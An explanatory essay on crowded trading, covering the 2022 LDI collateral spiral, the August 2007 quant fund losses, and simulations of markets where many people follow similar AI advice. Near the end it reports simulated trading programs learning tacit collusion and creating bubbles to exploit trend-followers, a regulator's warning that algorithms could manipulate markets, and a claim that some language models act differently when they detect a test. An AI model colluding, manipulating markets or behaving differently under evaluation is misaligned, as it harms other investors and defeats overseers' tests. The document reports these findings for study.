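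Higher interest rates had improved many pension schemes' finances, because the present value of the pensions they owed fell by more than the value of their assets. They still had to sell because their lenders wanted cash at once, while the pensions were not due for decades. The loop depended only on many funds having borrowed against the same asset under similar collateral rules, not on a faulty forecast of gilt prices.

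In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, with further reserves for other risks. A fund with that much spare collateral does not need to sell after a smaller rise. But if all funds kept only the minimum, they would still run out of collateral at about the same point.

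## Crowded trading strategies and the quantitative fund losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable American hedge funds suddenly lost money, although the stock market ended the week higher. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. These quantitative funds, or quants, chose their trades with statistical models. They had arranged their holdings to protect against a general fall in share prices, but many of them held the same shares. When many investors hold similar positions, which is called crowding, one investor's exit moves prices against the rest.

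When many investors use the same trading strategy, competition can erode its profits over several years. If a few of them close their positions in a hurry, the others can also suffer large losses within days.

### Buying yesterday's losers

A market-neutral fund buys some shares and sells others short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of one group of shares and shorts $100 million of another. If both groups fall 5%, the fund loses $5 million on the first and gains $5 million on the second. If the first group falls 4% and the second falls 5%, the fund makes $1 million. Its profit depends on the difference between the two groups' returns, not on the direction of the market.

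Funds keep their methods secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied a simple rule that economists had described in 1990. Each day the rule buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to the gap:

weight of share i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return)

Here N is the number of shares, and a negative weight is a short position. The table applies the rule to four shares, with $300 in long positions and $300 in short positions.

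| Share | Yesterday's return | Difference from the average of 1% | Today's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | +3 points | Short $300 |
| B | +1% | 0 | None |
| C | 0% | −1 point | Buy $100 |
| D | −1% | −2 points | Buy $200 |

If A then falls 1%, D rises 1% and the others stay where they are, the rule makes $5. If A rises another 1% and D falls another 1%, it loses $5.

The rule makes money when prices overshoot and then partly reverse. This often happens when somebody sells in a hurry, because the price has to drop to attract buyers. Anyone who buys then earns a reward for providing liquidity, much as a dealer does. But if a large fund sells D for several days running, D keeps falling, and the rule loses money because it keeps buying. Khandani and Lo could therefore use the rule's losses as a sign that somebody was liquidating a large portfolio.

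### Shrinking profits and rising leverage

Competition removes this kind of profit because the traders' own buying moves the price. If a share usually rebounds by 1% after a bad day, traders who know this will buy it immediately. After they have pushed the price up by 0.8%, only 0.2% is left for anyone else.

Khandani and Lo simulated the rule on several thousand American shares from 1995 to August 2007 and calculated the leverage a fund would have needed each year to match the rule's 1998 return. Leverage here is the total of long and short positions divided by the fund's own capital. A fund with $100 million long and $100 million short has leverage of 2:1 if its capital is $100 million and 8:1 if its capital is $25 million. A trading profit of $2 million is a 2% return on the larger capital and an 8% return on the smaller.

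| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 |

Nobody could have earned the simulated 1995 return of 345% a year, because the simulation ignores the cost of trading thousands of shares every day. Competition is also only one reason for the decline, and Khandani and Lo mention calmer markets, better technology and changes in trading rules as others. In 1995 share prices usually moved in steps of at least 12.5 cents, or about 0.6% of the average share price in their sample. By 2001 the step was one cent, so anyone who made money by buying from impatient sellers earned less on each trade.

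Meanwhile, more money was going into such strategies. Among the hedge funds in one large database, those that bought and shorted shares managed over $160 billion by the start of 2007. When a strategy earned less per dollar invested, its managers borrowed more to maintain the returns that investors expected. The borrowing also magnified any losses, but low volatility made it look safe. Since these funds buy what others are selling, their trading probably helped to keep the market calm, as the trading of well-capitalised institutions does in Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's model.

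### What happens to published predictors

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines whether profits shrink more generally, using 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do best. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep outperforming others. For each characteristic, McLean and Pontiff simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorted the fifth with the lowest.

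The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the period that its original study covered. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

Three explanations of why a predictor worked imply different patterns of decline in its return. If it was only luck, the return should vanish as soon as the original data end. Researchers who try many predictors and publish the best ones will pick some that worked by luck, just as central banks may have done when they chose which measure of money to target. If the return is a reward for taking risk, it should survive publication, because investors must still bear the risk. If other investors were making a mistake, publication should attract traders who exploit the mistake and so reduce it.

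McLean and Pontiff treat the first decline, 26%, as the most that luck could explain, since some traders will have read the studies before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published findings. This fits other evidence that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and that returns fell less where the shares were expensive or risky to trade.

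Later studies disagree about how many predictors were real. In 2020 Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang tested 452 of them while giving very small companies less weight, and 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. In 2023 Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen concluded that most predictors do replicate and work in other countries. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a predictor that works mainly among tiny companies may be real but of little use to a large fund.

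The effect of publication is also in doubt. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Unpublished predictors fade too. A computer can generate thousands of them by combining items from company accounts without any theory. Those that worked in the original data later keep about 51% of their returns, compared with 53% for published predictors. Traders may have found some of the unpublished patterns themselves, and cheaper trading could have reduced returns on both kinds of predictor. But the similar declines make it hard to say how much of the fall in published predictors' returns came from people using the research.

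McLean and Pontiff also found that after a predictor was published, the portfolio based on it moved more closely with portfolios based on other published predictors and less closely with those based on predictors not yet published. A likely reason is that the same traders had begun to trade on all the published predictors. An investor who spread money over ten published strategies might therefore be less diversified than the original data suggested.

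### 6 to 10 August 2007

By August 2007, trouble in the market for risky American mortgages had already brought down two funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns. Khandani and Lo think a large firm, perhaps one that had lost money on mortgages, then hurriedly closed a market-neutral share portfolio. Shares would have been much easier to sell than mortgages. The timing also fits, because firms usually finish valuing their holdings in the first days of the next month, so managers may have first seen the full extent of their July losses in early August.

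The table shows how the contrarian rule would have performed that week with ordinary leverage and with the 8:1 leverage that Khandani and Lo considered more realistic.

| Day | S&P 500 | Rule at 2:1 | Rule at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.4% | +0.5% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
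| Friday 10 August | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

On Tuesday and Wednesday the rule lost heavily while the market rose. Khandani and Lo infer that the firm closing its portfolio was selling the shares it owned and buying back the ones it had shorted. This would push the prices of the two groups in opposite directions and leave the index almost unchanged.

Suppose two funds each own $100 million of one group of shares and are short $100 million of another, with $25 million of capital, so each has leverage of 8:1. One fund closes its positions, which lowers the price of the first group by 3% and raises that of the second by 3%. The other fund loses $6 million, or 24% of its capital, without having traded. It now has $200 million of positions on $19 million of capital, or leverage of 10.5:1. To get back to 8:1, it has to close $48 million of them, which moves prices further against anyone else with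 the same holdings. Portfolio insurers and banks with VaR limits could set off the same loop, but here it can happen without a fall in the market.

Khandani and Lo think many funds cut their positions in this way before trading opened on Thursday, either by choice or because lenders required it. The losses continued that day, and the wider market fell too. Other news also worried investors, including that the French bank BNP Paribas had stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments.

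On Friday, once the selling stopped or new buyers noticed the odd prices, the shares returned most of the way to where they had been. Khandani and Lo regard this reversal as the best evidence for a forced sale. If prices had moved because investors had learned something about the companies, there would have been little reason for them to move back a day later.

A fund with leverage of 8:1 that kept its positions all week would have lost only 1.7%. If it had halved those positions on Thursday evening, it would have missed half of Friday's gain and ended the week down about 14%. Cutting risk after such losses was prudent for each fund but made the losses worse for all of them.

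Losses varied widely among funds. Renaissance Technologies told investors that one of its main funds had lost 8.7% so far in August, and a Highbridge fund was down 18%. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Viniar's figure, taken literally, is almost impossible. The trading rule that Khandani and Lo simulated lost only 7.6 standard deviations over three days, measured by its volatility in 2006. If returns followed a normal distribution with that volatility, a loss that large would occur about once in 800 billion years. Viniar's figure is therefore better evidence of a bad estimate of risk than of bad luck. Khandani and Lo conclude that either extreme losses are much more common than a normal distribution implies, or volatility is usually low but sometimes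 jumps.

The same rule had done well through most of August 1998, when Russia's default was causing huge losses at Long-Term Capital Management. Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer firms combined bond trading with market-neutral share trading, less money followed such share strategies, and the funds used less leverage. All three had changed by 2007, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of crowding, but it suggests that a strategy's risk can depend on who else is using it.

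### Evidence from individual trades

In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for more direct evidence of the liquidation in about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 American companies. They ranked the companies on five measures that quantitative funds often use, such as recent earnings growth and the value of a company's assets relative to its share price. Funds that use these measures buy shares of companies at one end of the ranking and short those at the other, so if the funds were closing their positions, trading should have been unusually heavy at both ends.

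In early August the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between companies, whereas before July they had never explained more than 5%. The portfolios that bought cheap companies had also been losing money since the start of July. Investors often avoid cheap, struggling companies when credit is tight, so these losses alone would prove little, but the trading volume suggests that funds were already closing positions.

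To find out when the heaviest selling happened, Khandani and Lo ran a version of the contrarian rule that traded every five minutes. The results pointed to a brief liquidation on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market open until about 1 p.m. That Monday, the five-minute version applied to all 1,500 companies lost money for the first time in the four weeks of daily results they report, although the version that traded once a day still made a small profit.

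The five-minute rule earned about 0.05% per trade in late July and lost 0.19% per trade on 8 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that many short-term traders, who normally buy when others need to sell, stopped doing so that day. Hedge funds had taken over much of the role of the stock exchange's specialists but, unlike them, could leave the market whenever they liked. A trader who stayed, following the daily rule on 8 or 9 August and holding the positions for five days, would have made 8 to 9% without extra leverage.

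All of this evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no records of any fund's holdings, loans or trades. They call their conclusions tentative and speculative. They cannot say who sold first, or whether a lender forced the sale or several managers decided to reduce risk without realising how many others held the same shares. In 2007 they wrote that people directly involved already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those people might not have known all of it.

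### Which model failed?

Khandani and Lo use a hypothetical example to show why the losses are weak evidence of the quality of the funds' forecasts. Several large funds follow a strategy with no predictive value, buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. If one fund closes its positions quickly, the others lose money even though their forecasts are no worse than before. The size of their losses depends on how much the first fund sells and how fast.

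On this view, the quantitative funds lost money together because they held the same shares. They had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial software to build their portfolios. Khandani and Lo conclude that the losses did not come from a failure of any particular algorithm. Their simulated rule also recovered, earning an average of 0.18% a day over the remaining 15 trading days of August. That was slightly more than its average for the year, though 15 days are too few to be conclusive.

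A fund needs one model to forecast which shares will do better and another to estimate how much it could lose. In August 2007 the forecasting models may have been sound, but the risk models were wrong because they did not account for other funds selling the same shares. Matthew Rothman, an analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, wrote at the time that the risk models were "not calibrated for quant managers/models becoming our own asset class". Khandani and Lo agree that the models may have failed in this way. Risk models based on past prices treated volatility as a property of the shares, but it also depended on how many funds might have to sell them at once.

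The two kinds of model overlap somewhat, however. Khandani and Lo describe a gamble that pays $100,000 with a probability of 98% and loses $1 million otherwise. Its average payoff is $78,000, but a player has an 82% chance of winning all of the first ten rounds, and would then value the gamble at $100,000. If occasional crashes are a normal part of market-neutral trading, funds that estimated their returns from calm years overestimated those too.

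Re-estimating the models would have helped with the slow erosion of profits, which shows up in the data year by year. The danger that many funds will sell the same holdings at once does not show up in the same way beforehand, and steady profits in calm years can even encourage funds to borrow more. To measure this danger, a fund would have to know what its competitors own, how much they have borrowed and when they would sell, and Khandani and Lo point out that even this might not be enough. All the funds would be safer if they all borrowed less, but each could earn more by borrowing while the others held back.

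### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds lost money again in the summer of 2025, but more slowly. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) describes steady underperformance from June to late July and finds unusual correlations between the factors the funds trade on. MSCI considers an unwinding of crowded positions a plausible cause. It also sells some of the portfolio software that Khandani and Lo thought had made funds' holdings alike. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs put the funds' loss for July at roughly 2%, and that they recovered about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month.

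October 2025 looked more like August 2007. Reuters reported in *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October says Goldman Sachs* (2025) that quantitative funds had one of their worst four-day stretches in almost two years and were down about 1.8% for the month. They lost on both the shares they owned and the shares they had shorted, as funds rushed to close similar positions. Reuters quoted one comment describing the episode as "a textbook example" of a quantitative fund unwind, not the result of a new view of companies' earnings. Funds run by human stock pickers stayed roughly level, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*. The first losses in 2007 also fell almost entirely on quantitative funds.

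Goldman lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, so it can see their positions, which Khandani and Lo could not. But its figures come from notes to clients, and outsiders cannot check them. The average loss was also much smaller than the losses that made news in 2007, although one large Renaissance fund reportedly lost about 15% by 10 October. The reports do not describe a rebound like the one on 10 August 2007, so it is less clear that prices had moved only because funds were selling.

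In 2026 the losses spread beyond quantitative funds. Between 22 June and early July, quantitative funds' average return for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8% as crowded trades went wrong, according to Mackenzie and Cooper in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. Stock pickers then lost money too. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week as AI Trades Unwound* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) cites Goldman data on stock-picking, quantitative and multi-strategy funds. From the start of the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, these three groups never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day, but they did on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026. In the week to 20 November, hedge funds as a whole lost more than 3%, their worst week since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

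Many of these funds had bought shares in the same AI-related companies, so they could lose money together even without similar algorithms. But the 2026 losses are weaker evidence of a pure unwind than those of October 2025. AI shares were falling sharply across whole markets, and investors may have been selling because they had changed their minds about what the companies were worth.

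## What happens when many people follow similar AI advice

The quantitative funds that lost money together in August 2007 had each chosen their own models but still ended up with similar holdings. People who ask a chatbot what to do with their savings may also get similar advice, without knowing who else has asked. If the advisers share a mistake, adding more of the same kind will not correct it. Most of the evidence on how markets respond when many people follow similar AI advice comes from simulations, because researchers have little data on which trades follow such advice.

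### The use of AI for financial advice

In a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey cited in *Machine Spirits* (2026), 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money, and almost a third used it for personal finance every week. Among AI users, 37% had asked for investment research or recommendations. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 Investing.com survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions, and 24% named herding as a concern.

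These people rely on a small number of companies. According to figures that Kohli cites, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. A single service can also reach a very large audience. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, mention an assistant from the Chinese company Ant Group that recommends investment products to tens of millions of people. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

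The surveys do not measure the adoption share, since someone can ask a chatbot about a fund and then ignore the answer. People often fail to act even on their own views. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) contrasts human retail investors, whose stated expectations are often only weakly related to what they own, with AI trading agents, which trade almost directly on theirs. The adoption share could therefore rise without any new users if people who now ask for advice start letting an agent act on it.

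### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose N investors each ask an AI adviser what a share is worth, and the price settles at the average of the answers. Each answer has an error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

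As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. The table shows the typical error (the standard deviation) of the average when a single answer is typically wrong by $10.

| Number of investors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $4.36 | $7.42 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $3.30 | $7.11 |
| 1 million | $0.01 | $3.16 | $7.07 |

If ρ is 0.5, half the variance remains however many investors there are. Two investors with unrelated errors would also have a typical average error of $7.07, so the million investors are only as accurate as two independent ones. In general the effective number of independent decision-makers is

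N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

which approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

Correlated errors matter less if the errors are small. Suppose a new generation of models raises the correlation between advisers' errors, ρ, from 0.2 to 0.5 but cuts the variance of those errors, σ², from 100 to 30. The variance that cannot be averaged away, ρσ², then falls from 20 to 15, so the price becomes more accurate even though the errors are more correlated.

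### How alike language models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models behave more alike. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They used a regression to remove each model's response to the gap between price and value, because trading on that gap pushes the price towards the share's value. They then measured how closely the remaining behaviour was correlated between each pair of models.

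The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes between models' answers. The variance of a single model's remaining behaviour was 0.021, and averaging over models could not remove 0.010 of it, or about 48%. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this remaining behaviour need not be a mistake, since a model may be right to take analysts' views into account.

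The seven models form 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model can shift more than a quarter of the data, and the reported p-values of 0.001 or less are probably too low. Averaging five answers also removes some random variation, so single answers given to different users would be less alike than the averages.

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of two models coming from the same company, and concluded that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. The evidence for this is weak, because they list eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of these include only three same-company pairs. They also do not report how σ² changes with capability, so the experiment does not show whether better models raise the floor ρσ² or only the correlation.

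### A market of AI traders

Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. The AI traders saw recent prices and a noisy signal of the true value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. All the AI traders in a run used the same model.

The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. With no random traders left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 to 2.10, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, left the largest gap because it traded most cautiously. The traders' similar behaviour did no harm here because they were all responding to roughly correct information.

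In another experiment, every AI trader saw eight comments per round claiming that the value signal was 25 to 30% too high. If the signal is 120, a trader who believes this will think the share is worth about 92 to 96, and will sell at 100 instead of buying. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Between 42% and 68% of the AI traders' orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed.

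The comments also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. No trader saw a contrary opinion, and each condition had only three runs. The result is good evidence that AI traders can turn from steadying a market to distorting it when they all read the same false information. It is weaker evidence that more capable models are riskier, because the researchers supplied the shared error themselves and never mixed different models in one market.

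### A simulated market of AI-advised clients

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a larger simulation of 20 shares, whose underlying returns come from American data for 1990 to 2022. The simulated clients use AI agents that form opinions about shares, choose a portfolio, check its risk and trade. The agents follow programmed rules instead of running language models.

Each agent's opinion has a part common to all providers, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. For a large number of clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

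1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in opinions that is specific to the client, and c is the share of the rest that is common to all providers. H, the sum of providers' squared market shares, measures their concentration and is 0.66 for chatbots in September 2026. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, which gives an effective number of 2.0. An unlimited number of equally small providers would raise it only to 3.5.

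The result depends heavily on h, which Kohli assumes rather than measures. The effective number would be 1.5 if h were 0.2 and about 12 if h were 0.9. A chatbot that knows a client's debts, age and plans might give much more personal advice than one that answers a general question about a share.

Many of the agents also follow automatic risk rules. Half have a volatility target, which works like a VaR limit and cuts a client's holdings when estimated volatility gets too high. Three in ten halve a client's holdings when the portfolio falls 15% from its peak. The agents check these rules every day and trade immediately. Clients also consult the agents more often after large market moves.

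Kohli measures tail selling by the five-day market fall, caused by the agents' own trading, that is exceeded in only 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when the agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that used the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered days.

The concentration of providers made little difference to these falls. The table shows how tail selling changed when Kohli altered one market feature at a time, with the agents holding 5% of the market.

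| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| More personal advice (h raised to 0.8) | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on the agents' trading | −35% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| Spread trades, trading limit and varied settings together | −63% |

The limit takes effect when the agents' trading passes 20% of a normal day's volume, and then caps that trading at 10%. It was in force on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two measures, because the agents then seldom all tried to sell at once. The combination had no measurable cost for clients.

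More providers did not help because clients who act on opinions about companies mostly move money between shares. A client who prefers one company buys its shares and sells another's. This can cause crowding in particular shares but little selling across the market as a whole. Under a volatility rule, agents sell everything, and those with similar settings do so on the same days.

The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings between agents cut tail selling by 65%, and spreading the trades over five days cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, spreading the trades cut tail selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Agents with volatility targets all face the same volatile market however slowly they trade, but they need not all react at the same level of volatility. The loss rule triggers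 a few very large sales, which do less damage when spread out.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI-advised clients holding 10% of the market. In 2020, the clients' trading deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three measures in place. In the long decline of 2008, it made the final low 1.5 points shallower, because the clients sold early and bought back before the bottom. These figures partly count the same selling twice, because funds with up to $2 trillion already follow some form of volatility rule, and their past sales helped produce the returns that Kohli treats as the market's underlying movement.

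The modest falls also depend on an assumption about how orders move prices. In the main simulations, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much, which keeps the loop gain low. When Kohli made price moves proportional to order size and gave every agent a risk rule, raising the agents' share of the market from 5% to 20% increased the five-day fall from 3.1% to 10.5%.

### Comparing the two simulations

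Both studies suggest that adding providers does little to reduce the effect of an error they all share. When Kohli gave every agent the same false bad news, the market fell by about 1.2% with today's concentration of providers and by about 1.3% with ten equal providers. But the studies are not independent on this point, because Kohli took c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' 21 pairs, and any flaw in that estimate affects both. The estimate also comes from models trading one share in invented scenarios, whereas Kohli applies it to opinions about 20 shares.

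Ross and colleagues think AI traders endanger the whole market when their judgements are correlated, while Kohli blames automatic rules that make them sell at the same time. Much of this difference comes from the design of the simulations. In a market with one share, traders who are all pessimistic can only sell it, whereas with 20 shares they can move into others. Ross and colleagues' traders also had no volatility targets, so their experiments could not have revealed the effect Kohli found.

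Concentration can still do harm, despite Kohli's result. When false news affected only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40% and 0.19% if it served 10%. Having many providers limits the damage from one provider's mistake, while varied risk rules help when everyone is wrong or frightened at once.

### When it pays to leave first

In both simulations, traders mainly react to prices, news and risk, but they can also react to what they expect others to do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to argue that AI amplifies the financial system's existing weaknesses, such as high borrowing and a shortage of buyers. The reasons include common data, speed and strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it.

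A bank run is the standard example. Suppose a depositor can withdraw $100 today, or wait and receive $103 if the bank survives and $50 if it fails. Waiting pays more on average only if the chance of failure is below 3/53, or about 5.7%. Each withdrawal raises that chance, so a few withdrawals can make withdrawing the better choice for everyone else. AI agents that monitor the same data could all reach this conclusion within minutes, before the bank or the authorities can respond.

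Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that crises will be faster and more severe, and that their likelihood depends on how well the authorities engage with AI. They recommend that authorities develop their own AI systems, connect them directly to private firms' AI systems and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

Fu and colleagues placed 15 AI depositors in a simulated bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of 35 runs, and it failed every time with four of the models. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to leave without notice, the failure rate dropped to 26%.

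The 77% figure does not estimate how often real AI advisers would cause a run. Fu and colleagues chose a bank fragile enough that a run was possible but not inevitable. Their depositors also reported a probability of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds, and the computer used that probability to draw the decision at random. A depositor who reports 5% every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, so even calm depositors would produce many withdrawals.

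Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared language models with Q-learning programs, which try different actions and keep a running estimate of how well each one works in each situation. They found that the Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to runs. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied from model to model and was hard to predict. This seems at odds with Ross and colleagues' picture of models that think increasingly alike, though the tasks differed. Models that react similarly to a share's price may still make different guesses about what other investors will do.

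### AI speculators that plan around other traders

A program that learns how others respond can also exploit them. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises two simulation studies with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. In one, Q-learning programs learned to trade on information about an asset's value. They often learned to trade less aggressively, as members of a cartel would, rather than compete away most of their profits, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

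The programs reached this result in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they learned that if one of them traded aggressively, the price would cross a threshold and the others would trade aggressively in return. When prices were very noisy, they stopped using aggressive strategies after some bad early results. Goldstein calls this second pattern "artificial stupidity". In both cases prices carried less information and trading became more costly for others.

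The other study let the programs plan several steps ahead and added trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $110. The programs might buy until the price reaches $115, wait while the trend-followers push it to $120, and then sell to them. Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that such a scheme is hard to sustain because each speculator will want to sell before the others once the price is high. The simulated programs still learned to create and exploit bubbles together when trend-following was strong.

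J. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed that well-informed speculators can make trends worse. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a result of this kind for agents that learn. AI advice could also turn people into trend-followers. Kohli cites research from 2024 in which language models' forecasts relied on recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. If many people follow such forecasts, a speculator who knows this can predict what they will buy next.

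Predictable mistakes may instead attract traders who correct them. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, argues that investors who use the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, and that professional managers can profit by trading against them. That would push prices back towards their true value. But Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, points out that people hesitate to trade against price movements they can't explain, as buyers do in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash. Kohli's simulation includes neither speculators who exploit the crowd nor professionals who trade against it, so it could be wrong in either direction.

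Goldstein finds experiments on trading programs more credible than experiments on people, because a program behaves the same way in a simulation as in a real market. That may be true of a simple Q-learning program, but its behaviour also depends on its competitors and on how prices respond, and in a simulation the researchers choose both. Brunnermeier adds that some language models have behaved differently when they detected signs of a test.

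### What central banks have found

Central banks have warned of herding caused by AI and begun tests, but have not yet measured it. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) compared assessments by five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank, and found herding among the risks they mentioned most often.

In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) adds that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest financial stability report named AI as a significant risk. That figure is weak evidence about herding, because the contacts' worries included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.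 Barr also warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

The European Central Bank published Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), it found that institutions sharing a technology can face the same risks even when they use it for different tasks. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to pick shares would not trade alike, but a fault in the model could disrupt both.

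The Bank of England is running its own simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes plans to test whether herding by AI agents could amplify a sell-off. The Bank may also study whether developers could write public policy goals into the agents' objectives, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discuss whether widespread use of AI tools could change customers' behaviour on a large scale. One member suggests that agents that drive such behaviour would need stronger controls, including a way to switch them off.

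In a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier suggests that regulators require a variety of trading architectures, which would make it harder for AI traders to collude. This differs from adding providers, the remedy that failed in Kohli's simulation, because ten companies selling similar language models would still supply only one architecture. Anand and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture of language models and Q-learning programs might react less uniformly, though it could also be harder to predict.

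### Evidence from outside finance

Field evidence on the effects of shared advice is scarce. Goldstein says no available data show which financial traders rely on which algorithms. Even the route-planner results for Florence, Milan and Rome came from simulated traffic.

Other studies also find that models make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study cited by Ross and colleagues, Elliot Kim and others compared more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would match a third of the time. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that more capable models are more likely to make the same mistakes. These tests support Ross and colleagues' main finding with far more models, but they use fixed questions and do not show what happens when people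 act on the answers.

Shared errors can do harm even where no market price is involved, as in hiring. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, about 3 in 10,000 qualified applicants are rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same screening tool, and it gives each of them the same answer about an applicant, one in five are rejected by all five. Each employer's error rate is still 20%, so none of them would notice a problem by checking its own decisions.

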